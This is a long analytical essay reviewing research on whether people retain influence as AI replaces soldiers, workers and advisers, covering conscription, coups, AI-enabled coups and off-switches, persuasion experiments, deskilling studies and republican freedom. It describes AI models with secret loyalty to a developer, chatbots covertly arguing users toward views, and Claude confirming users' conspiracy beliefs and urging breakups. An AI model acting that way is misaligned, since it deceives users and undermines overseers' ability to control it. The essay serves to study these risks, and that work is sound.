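Armies at war were about 2 million men larger after 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a campaign. Onorato and colleagues found no general jump in army size after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. France's revolutionary army of 1794 was about twice as large as its biggest army of the 1740s, while its army of 1918 was more than six times as large as Napoleon's in 1812.

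It seems unlikely that governments built railways because they already wanted big armies, since private companies owned most of the track and governments that expected a war tended to take over existing lines rather than build more. Britain's army also grew much more than its navy, which had much less use for trains. Between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, the army grew by 1,231 per cent and the navy by a little over 150 per cent.

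After 1970, the share of the population under arms fell by about two percentage points. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to missiles and other weapons that can hit distant targets precisely. This half of their argument is weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears when the sample leaves out both world wars. But some great powers had stopped relying on mass armies. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973.

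### Whether soldiers won the vote

Conscription is a tax collected as labour, so governments may have had to offer political rights in return, as early modern rulers did to raise money. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested this in countries where some men still lacked the vote. In 1,371 country-years of data, governments extended the vote to more men 47 times. Without conscription, the chance of an extension in any year was about 1.5 per cent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 11.9 per cent in wartime and 2.3 per cent in peacetime, though the peacetime difference could easily be due to chance.

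A bargain fits this pattern better than fear of armed men returning home. If governments had acted out of fear, they should have made concessions mainly after wars ended, and should have given up other powers as well. But Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and wider moves to democracy, even just after wars. Canada's case looks more like a bargain. In 1917 it needed conscripts for the First World War, but conscription was unpopular, so it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21. Still, the wartime estimate depends on a small number of cases.

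If machines fought instead of conscripts, governments would lose this reason to extend the vote, but they would not necessarily take it away from people who already had it. Britain and the United States have not had conscription for more than fifty years, and neither disenfranchised the men it stopped drafting. This is encouraging evidence that people can keep their political influence after they stop being useful as soldiers. But both countries still recruited volunteers from among their voters and needed everyone else to work and pay taxes.

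### Unarmed campaigns and the soldiers sent to stop them

People can also use physical influence against their own rulers, and they have succeeded more often without violence. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the record to 2019, counting only campaigns to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. It found almost the same success rates as the earlier study, 51 per cent for non-violent campaigns and 26 per cent for violent ones.

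Chenoweth's explanation is that unarmed movements attract more people, from more parts of society, and so have more ways to win over the people the government relies on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, white business owners began to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes and boycotts. According to Nepstad (2012), the 2008 study found that non-violent movements were 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defected, but that defections had no measurable effect on whether armed struggles succeeded.

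The 46 is probably a ratio of odds, because more than half of all non-violent campaigns succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a 46-fold difference in probability. If so, a movement with a 30 per cent chance of success would have a 95 per cent chance once the security forces defected. Even that may exaggerate the effect of defection, because soldiers often change sides when they can already see the government is losing.

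Non-violent campaigns have become less successful. Their success rate reached 65 per cent in the 1990s but has been below 34 per cent since 2010, while that of violent campaigns has fallen to 8 per cent. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements themselves:

- At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010.
- Movements relied more on street demonstrations, which people can organise quickly online, and less on general strikes.
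- More than half of non-violent movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third.

Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and to find dissidents through the digital tools that organisers use. Chenoweth gives this less weight, but it may matter more as surveillance gets cheaper. Borretti expects AI to let governments assign an expert AI analyst to every citizen, which would make it hard for a movement to grow large enough to win anyone over.

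Chenoweth counts a campaign as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak, but such a success is weak evidence of who will rule afterwards. Sudan's protesters brought down Omar al-Bashir in 2019 when the army turned against him, but two years later the army seized power. The data may also leave out many unarmed movements because governments crushed them before they grew large enough to count. Even so, a government whose police and soldiers were machines would have little reason to fear defections, unless the machines were designed to refuse unlawful orders.

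### Why coups succeed or collapse within days

Soldiers can also use their position to take power. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains a coup as a coordination problem among officers. In his account, most officers want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. If they all expect the coup to succeed, few resist and it succeeds, even if most of them dislike the plotters.

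Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable. They often seize the national broadcaster and announce that they are in control long before they are. Senior commanders have an advantage because they can call meetings and issue orders that make everyone else's compliance seem likely. Singh drew on interviews with participants in Ghana's many coup attempts and on worldwide data from the second half of the twentieth century.

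The same mechanism can save a government. In April 1961 French generals seized Algiers to stop Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal to disobey them, conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, and the revolt collapsed within days. Ingesson and colleagues consider this an exception. They found that coups were no rarer in democracies with conscription, so arming many ordinary citizens did not by itself protect democracy. They also point out that conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973. Conscripts find it hard to organise a joint refusal, and their officers are professionals.

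### What loyal AI would replace

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need to win people over. Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, interviewed Davidson about the paper and began with how people stage coups without AI. Plotters have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to keep the state running and most other people not to resist. AI systems that could fight, administer and plan could do much of this for a handful of people. The paper identifies three dangers:

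| Danger | How it could lead to a coup | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | A head of government has military and civil-service AI obey him personally | AI that follows the law and refuses to help with coups; no single person in command of most of it |
| Secret loyalty | A developer trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users | Independent audits of models and how developers train them; strong security inside AI companies |
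| Exclusive access | A few people use AI that nobody else has to plan, hack or design weapons | Sharing capabilities with several institutions; reporting what the most advanced AI can do and who uses it |

A calculation shows what is different about machines. Suppose an illegal order needs ten commanders, and each would independently obey with a probability of 80 per cent. The chance that all ten obey is

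0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11

If ten copies of one AI model replaced them and all responded in the same way, the chance would be 80 per cent. But Singh's account implies that real commanders watch each other and tend to move together rather than decide independently, so the true difference is smaller. The copies could also make refusal more dependable, because a model that reliably refused to help with a coup would refuse in every barracks at once, without having to guess what the other copies were doing.

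That makes the rules a model follows, and the power to change them, extremely important. "Follow the law" is a clear instruction when a general orders tanks into parliament, but much less clear when two people claim to have won an election and each has a court ruling. Somebody has to decide in advance whose ruling the system accepts, and whoever can change that setting may not need to persuade any soldiers. Armed forces will also resist safeguards that might stop their weapons from working in a war, especially if they expect their enemies to have no such safeguards.

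*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that a much smaller group than today will be able to disrupt a government once AI models with strong hacking abilities spread. Anthropic's Mythos is one such model, and the essay predicts that other companies' models, and eventually open models, will match it. Plotters could then attack important computer systems at a critical moment. This seems plausible, but disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. A group that disabled the ministries' computers would still need police officers to treat it as the government.

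### Automated weapons and the rules on human control

The war in Ukraine shows that fighting can be heavily automated and still involve many people. By 2025 Ukrainian officials attributed most battlefield casualties to drones. Human pilots flew most of these drones, though some could steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if they lost the pilot's signal. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. Yet that January President Volodymyr Zelensky had put Ukraine's forces at 880,000 people, between 2 and 3 per cent of the population and a higher share than great powers at war averaged in the nineteenth century.

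Some wars still require mass armies despite remote weapons, because people still hold ground, repair equipment and launch the drones. But a government needs far less equipment to control an unarmed population than to fight another army, so police and guards might depend on machines well before soldiers do.

The rules have developed more slowly than the weapons. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the armed forces develop or use them, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next month, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution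 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force.

These rules govern whether a person makes the decision but not how many people must agree. One general commanding ten thousand armed drones could satisfy a strict requirement for human control and still need almost nobody's cooperation to use them against a parliament.

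AI companies can now also refuse to help a government use force. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the department declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A company that can refuse acts as a check on a government, much as a reluctant general does. But voters did not choose the company, it might change its policy, and the government can look for a more willing supplier.

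### An off switch that nobody can afford to use

People might try to keep physical influence by making sure they can switch the machines off. Several groups would share that ability. One company may own the site, another may supply its electricity, a third may run its network, and a court or regulator may have the authority to order a shutdown. If the system also runs abroad, a second government has to agree. One reader of a LessWrong post pointed out that even today, most of a democracy's citizens could want a company to close a data centre without being able to force it to, because the law protects the company.

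Futerman's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* (2025) describes eight ways in which people could permanently lose their influence even if they could always switch AI off. The post assumes that developers know how to build powerful AI that shuts down when asked and never tries to prevent it, and that most AI does roughly what its users want. Futerman's mentors included David Duvenaud, Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas, so his work develops the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* rather than testing it independently.

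One of these routes is dependence. If AI ran the farms, hospitals and power grid, shutting it down could kill a great many people, and the old methods could no longer support such a complex society. Those who profited from the AI would lobby against a shutdown and could exaggerate the danger. People would still be able to shut the AI down, but no sane person would do it, so they could not use the possibility as a threat.

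Competition could also make the switch useless. A company that shut down its AI to correct it would fall behind rivals that kept theirs running. Suppose two companies would each end up with 8 if both paused to regain control, and 6 if neither did. If only one paused, it would get 2 and its rival 14. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both end up with 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an enforceable agreement to pause together would solve it. Futerman accepts that people's loss of influence would not be permanent as long as they could still reach such an agreement.

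Owners might also give up the off switch on purpose, because they come to believe that AI systems have moral rights or fear that a hacker or a rival board member would use it. Lawmakers might forbid arbitrary shutdowns. Even without any of this, AI systems whose ordinary goals happened to get in the way of shutdown would stay in use longer than others and could become more common over many generations.

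The argument from dependence is strongest when the only choice is to shut down all AI systems or none. Modern societies can't do without electricity, but operators often shut down individual power stations because others can take over. In the same way, a hospital with two unrelated AI systems could switch one off. An off switch is useful when a replacement is ready, whether that is another company's system or people who still know how to do the work. Both cost money, and competition pushes firms to avoid the expense. Switching suppliers also would not help if every supplier's model had the same fault.

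### Who needs to hold physical influence

None of this evidence suggests that ordinary people need weapons. Violent campaigns have failed far more often than non-violent ones, and conscript armies have not prevented coups. For protection from her government, the retired woman has relied on police officers and soldiers who would probably refuse to help it abolish elections, and on thousands of other people whose cooperation it would need.

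Accountable human command could serve much of the same purpose, but if a court orders a commander who controls all the machines to stand down, nobody can enforce the order. So no one person can be allowed to command all the force. It could be split, for example, among separate services that take orders from different authorities. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that rival security forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new force can provoke a coup, which is then more likely to turn into a civil war.

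The number of people who can refuse orders matters, as does their independence. A ruler with $1 billion to spend on buying loyalty could give 200,000 soldiers and police officers $5,000 each, but few would turn on their own families for that amount. If only 200 people supervised an automated force, the same money would give each of them $5 million. The ruler could also watch 200 people closely and replace anyone whose loyalty was in doubt. Automated forces would therefore need more protection against capture than human ones do, such as a requirement that several institutions consent before anyone can use them inside the country or change whom they obey.

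Governments can introduce such rules most easily while they still depend on human soldiers, who can refuse to serve beside machines that one person controls. Once machines replace those soldiers, people would have to persuade whoever commands the machines to give up some of that control. Japan's samurai, for example, had already lost their monopoly on arms by the time they rebelled.

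## Experiments and usage records on AI and human judgement

A soldier can refuse an unlawful order only if he recognises it as unlawful. If the AI system he uses for news falsely tells him that the opposition stole the election, he may help overturn the true result, believing he is defending it. Voters and owners can make similar mistakes. A retired woman might vote for a party that plans to cut her pension, or move her savings into a fund that will lose them. She would still formally control her vote and her savings, but whoever advised her would have more influence over how she used them.

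Sound judgement can't protect people by itself. Black Southerners understood very well what they were losing when states took away their votes, but understanding it didn't save their votes. But people who can't judge their own interests hold the other three kinds of influence only formally. They may also fail to notice that they have lost this ability, whereas someone who loses her savings soon finds out.

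### Open and hidden persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who are good at changing minds. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. Another group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the table shows changes relative to that group.

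| Who argued | Change in opinion, points | AI's lead over them, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them then returned and spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The coaching improved their results by about a point, which could be due to chance.

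AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, those who made more claims changed more minds, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and instruct the AI than on the audience.

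In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence relative to a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders still had a measurable effect on donations after four and a half months.

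All these people had agreed to a conversation in which somebody tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for whatever they liked. They built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

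The open conversation changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden argument changed it by 1 point, which could be chance. On a more sensitive measure based on three questions, the hidden argument did have an effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention of a basic income. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the chatbot's home page, but 40 per cent of the group still saw no mention of a basic income. The arguments also had little effect on those who saw them. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it few, but their opinions changed no more. A typical hidden attempt contained about 54 words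 on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

People who used the modified chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The contrast suggests that people are protected mainly by choosing what they talk about, since they show little ability to resist a long argument once it starts. At present they seldom ask AI about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of Americans' conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. A company that wanted a large effect would have to argue openly, and then users could leave and regulators act.

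That protection could weaken. An AI that summarises the news for a woman, answers her letters and talks to her every evening has many more chances to influence her than the chatbot had with these participants. Velez and colleagues also tested only one policy and changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train a model to favour an outlook across thousands of topics, though outside auditors would then have more chances to find the bias. A small effect also matters more when one company applies it to everybody. Shifting 1% of 20 million voters in the same direction would change 200,000 votes, whereas the biases of thousands of human canvassers partly cancel out.

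### Working without AI after using it

Relying on AI could also weaken people's ability to work things out for themselves. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty maths classes at a Turkish high school. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils who practised without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test taken without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints but withheld answers solved 127 per cent more practice problems than those who practised without AI, and did as well as them on the test.

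The hints therefore prevented the harm but did not improve what pupils could do alone. The problem is easy to miss because a teacher who saw the practice scores but not the test scores would have thought both chatbots were working very well.

Later experiments with adults had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. Participants did better while they had AI, but once the researchers took it away, their performance dropped sharply and they gave up sooner. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster. They understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it, and those who used AI passively did worst.

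Most of these studies lasted hours or weeks and followed people who were still learning. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4 per cent of their examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI.

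There are serious objections to the conclusion that doctors lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, though a loss of skill would probably have lowered it. Doctors might also have used AI for the harder cases or made less effort without it.

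Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
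| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so the loss may be temporary.

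The Norwegian trial makes a large lasting loss among experienced doctors unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7 per cent, with a margin of error from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Some less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

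Neither study had a group of doctors who never used AI, and this matters more than it may seem. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect on skill as

λ<sub>t</sub> = (unaided performance at time t after using AI) − (unaided performance at time t without ever having used AI)

where a negative λ means deskilling. Suppose a young doctor finds polyps in 30 per cent of examinations, would have reached 34 per cent through ordinary practice, and is still at 30 per cent after a year with AI. A before-and-after comparison shows no change, but λ is −4 points. The less experienced Norwegians did their last phase about 17 months after their first, so they might have improved without AI. The Turkish experiment avoids this problem because it had pupils who practised alone.

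Measuring lost skill in a workplace also takes a lot of testing. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes choosing at random who gets the tool and repeatedly testing what people can do without it. A single test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones would be too imprecise to detect the decline in the paper's example.

People can lose a skill without losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. The loss matters when people need the skill to check a machine's output or to take the work back. The pupils, programmers and doctors in these studies also had exams, wages or patients as reasons to keep up their skills. Under full automation, nobody would pay people to practise, so they would do it only if they enjoyed it or if a law or custom required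 it.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments show how AI can affect people's judgement, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four work at Anthropic, which has an interest in finding little harm. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the danger is real.

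They count a person as disempowered in a given situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, if her value judgements are not truly her own, or if her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

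| What AI could distort | A severe case | Moderate or severe conversations analysed | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 7,200 | 0.048% of all conversations |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only AI to say what is right | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 13,172 | 0.018% of all conversations |

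Severe cases were rare. The most common was the potential for severely distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe rates for values and actions were lower, but above one in 10,000. If the counts in the table are complete, moderate and severe cases together made up about 0.5 per cent of conversations for beliefs, 0.5 per cent for values and 0.9 per cent for actions.

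Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use, the figure was below 1 per cent.

The false beliefs usually began with a suspicion that the user brought and Claude agreed with. Claude seldom invented them. In some of the worst conversations, users described technical glitches or coincidences as signs of a conspiracy, and Claude called them proof. In others, it declared a user's partner a narcissist and told the user to leave. Some users asked Claude to write their messages to a romantic interest word for word and to tell them when to send them. A number of them later regretted it, often complaining that the message "wasn't me".

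In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Users gave lower ratings when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, but higher ratings when they had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Developers who train AI on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

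In the rated conversations, the problem also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. This might reflect changes in the AI or users' greater willingness to confide in it. The growth could also be only apparent, because as models make fewer simple mistakes, users complain about them less, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback.

The classifiers rate each conversation separately, so the ratings don't reflect whether a user checked Claude's answer with a friend, followed the advice a month later or came to regret it without saying so. The counts of actual harm are therefore probably too low, and the counts of potential harm could be wrong in either direction. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated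 everything "mild" would meet it whenever the human rating was not "severe". Rare events are also hard to count accurately. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases involving beliefs.

The study has no human comparison either. Friends, fortune-tellers and newspapers also confirm people's suspicions and tell them to leave their partners, and nobody knows whether they do so more or less often than Claude. The findings may not apply to other companies' chatbots, which behave differently and have different users, or to current versions of Claude, which has changed since December 2025.

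### Whether judgement fails first

If people lose their judgement before their other kinds of influence, protecting jobs and votes will come too late, because people will already have stopped using them well. They may still have time to defend those other kinds if they lose their judgement last.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments could lose human expertise. Information systems that compete for attention fill politics with visible crises. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions hand more decisions to AI. Officials and experts get less practice, and good analysts leave. Eventually nobody can challenge the AI's decisions, although people still vote and parliaments still pass budgets. Sahoo argues that rebuilding the lost expertise would by then cost more than any institution wanted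 to spend.

In Sahoo's simulation, human ability falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people gain formal ways to contest decisions and governments reserve some attention for high-impact problems. These dates depend on how quickly Sahoo assumes ability decays, and no experiment has measured that rate for an institution. The Norwegian doctors returned to their earlier level after they stopped using AI, which is evidence against rapid and permanent decay in individuals. But a ministry that has dismissed its analysts can't recover in the same way. Sahoo would require people to deliberate on some important decisions, even where AI deliberates better, to keep them in practice.

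The decline may also have begun before people handed anything to AI. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of Americans at or below the lowest level of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can't have contributed much to the rise. Changes in the population and in the test may explain part of it, and a poor reader can still have good political judgement. But if many people already struggle to assess what they read, they will find it harder to notice when they are relying on AI too much. Rules that only limited AI would then leave much of the problem unsolved.

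In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) instead calls culture the entry point for the drift that Kulveit et al. described, because people use the values they get from culture to govern the economy and the state. AI could displace people from culture by producing most of what they read and watch, by choosing what reaches them, and by replacing the friends and teachers with whom they work out what they think. People know when they have lost a job, but when their wants have changed they feel only that they want something else, so they have no reason to protest, boycott or vote against the change.

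The evidence is mixed on whether people would notice such a loss. Users in Velez and colleagues' study noticed when a chatbot had an agenda, even a restrained one. But participants in Hackenburg's study could not identify false claims, and most of the Claude users who had apparently adopted false beliefs kept believing them. These studies also measure changes in individuals while the people around them stay the same. If AI changed a whole society's values at once, there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

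The idea is also hard to test, because both contentment and complaints would be consistent with it. Sahoo proposes an index that would track how much popular culture people make, how much of the selection they do, how often they talk to each other rather than to AI, and how varied AI's output is. It would not ask people how they feel. The index could show that AI was displacing people from culture, but not that their judgement had got worse, since a person might read mostly AI-written books and think more clearly as a result.

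This evidence doesn't settle the order in which these changes happen, because no study has followed a population from its first use of AI through later changes in its skills, politics and work. The classroom and laboratory experiments show that ability can weaken after people use AI, within weeks or even a single session. That supports Sahoo's link between delegation and decay, though only on a small scale.

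### AI that improves people's judgement

Both Davidson and Duvenaud place much of their hope in good AI advice, and some experiments support that hope. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than the open conversation in their own study had. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. They add that AI's tendency to give people a lot of information could leave citizens better informed if the information is accurate and people can absorb it.

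AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who got worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved at maths by 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those who got no help. The difference between the gains from ChatGPT's help and from human tutors' help could have been due to chance. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor helped disadvantaged students to manage their own learning when its rules stopped it from giving them answers.

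So the effect depends heavily on what the AI is for, as the Turkish pupils' two chatbots showed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. An adviser needs some influence over a user's beliefs to correct her mistakes, and a dishonest adviser could use the same influence to mislead her.

People may not choose the adviser that is best for them. A pupil doing homework will prefer the chatbot that gives answers, and users in Anthropic's data gave high ratings to an AI that agreed with them. Schools can choose a more demanding adviser for their pupils, but a company that sells one to adults may lose customers, because adults make their own choice. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers train AI on how users fare over a longer period instead of on what pleases them at the time.

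The retired woman also needs a way to tell whether her adviser is honest. She could ask a second AI, but that would help only if it made different errors. If two advisers each miss 10 per cent of false claims, both will miss only 1 per cent if they err independently, but nearly 10 per cent if they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes. In the second case, their agreement will give her false confidence. She can't easily find out whether their errors are independent, but outside auditors could put the same questions to many models and publish where they fail together. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits for hidden persuasion, because a chatbot can influence its users only through its messages, which auditors can also read.

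## Whether people need control or only good outcomes

Suppose the retired woman's AI adviser passes every audit and judges her interests better than she does. If she let it vote and invest for her, she would probably end up better off. Whether she would also lose something depends on why her influence matters. If it matters only because it protects other goods, such as her income and safety, she could give it up without harm as long as something else protected them as reliably. But running one's own life, alone and with others, may also be part of living well, and then no outcome could fully make up for losing it.

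A hypothetical country helps separate these reasons. Its citizens elect an AI system to govern them and vote every four years on whether to keep it. For sixty years they keep it by huge majorities, because the hospitals are good and the streets are safe. By then the system controls the courts, the police and the election count so completely that a vote to dismiss it would have no effect. Nobody notices, because nobody wants to dismiss it and its policies haven't changed. Someone who cares only about outcomes has no complaint yet, though she may worry about future outcomes.

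### A kind master

The philosopher Pettit thinks the citizens have already lost their freedom. His article *Republicanism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a tradition that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American Republican Party. Republicans in this sense believe people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if he never uses it. American colonists made the same complaint about Britain, arguing that if Parliament could tax them one penny, it could also take all their money.

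The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the idea with the example of slaves whose master leaves them alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interfered, these slaves would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to read his master's moods and stay in favour would become freer over time. Republicans find this absurd and define freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power over you. By this standard, the AI government became the citizens' master only when they could no longer dismiss it, however many laws it had passed before then.

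Critics since William Paley in 1785 have answered that non-domination is just security against interference. A master who was certain to stay kind would provide that security. Pettit replies that republicans want to reduce the master's power, whereas his critics would settle for improving the master's character. This reply clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. The slavery example may also persuade people partly because real masters could sell a slave's children and often did, and it is harder to judge the case of a master who could never turn cruel.

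Republicans also disagree about what it takes to control power. Some think reliable rules that everyone knows are enough. An AI government that nobody could dismiss might meet that standard if its rules would hold under almost any circumstances. Others think the people affected must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly, and the AI government would fail that standard.

This kind of control can include a delay. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse to return it sooner without dominating her, because he is following her instructions. Citizens could similarly tell an AI government to step down only after two votes a year apart, which would protect them from acting in a moment of panic.

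People can be free from domination even if nobody needs their work. Pettit told Persuasion that for the Romans, having a boss made a person unfree. Some republicans therefore support an unconditional basic income, so that nobody has to accept an abusive employer or depend on charity. Losing a job could even make someone freer, as long as no official could stop her payments at will.

### Whether a good enough ruler could be worth the loss

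The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this argument to a superintelligent AI that is friendly to people. Citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and they could not overthrow something far more intelligent than they are. He concludes that such an AI would dominate them however well it treated them. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would dominate people in the same way. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, which many people who value freedom would be reluctant to do.

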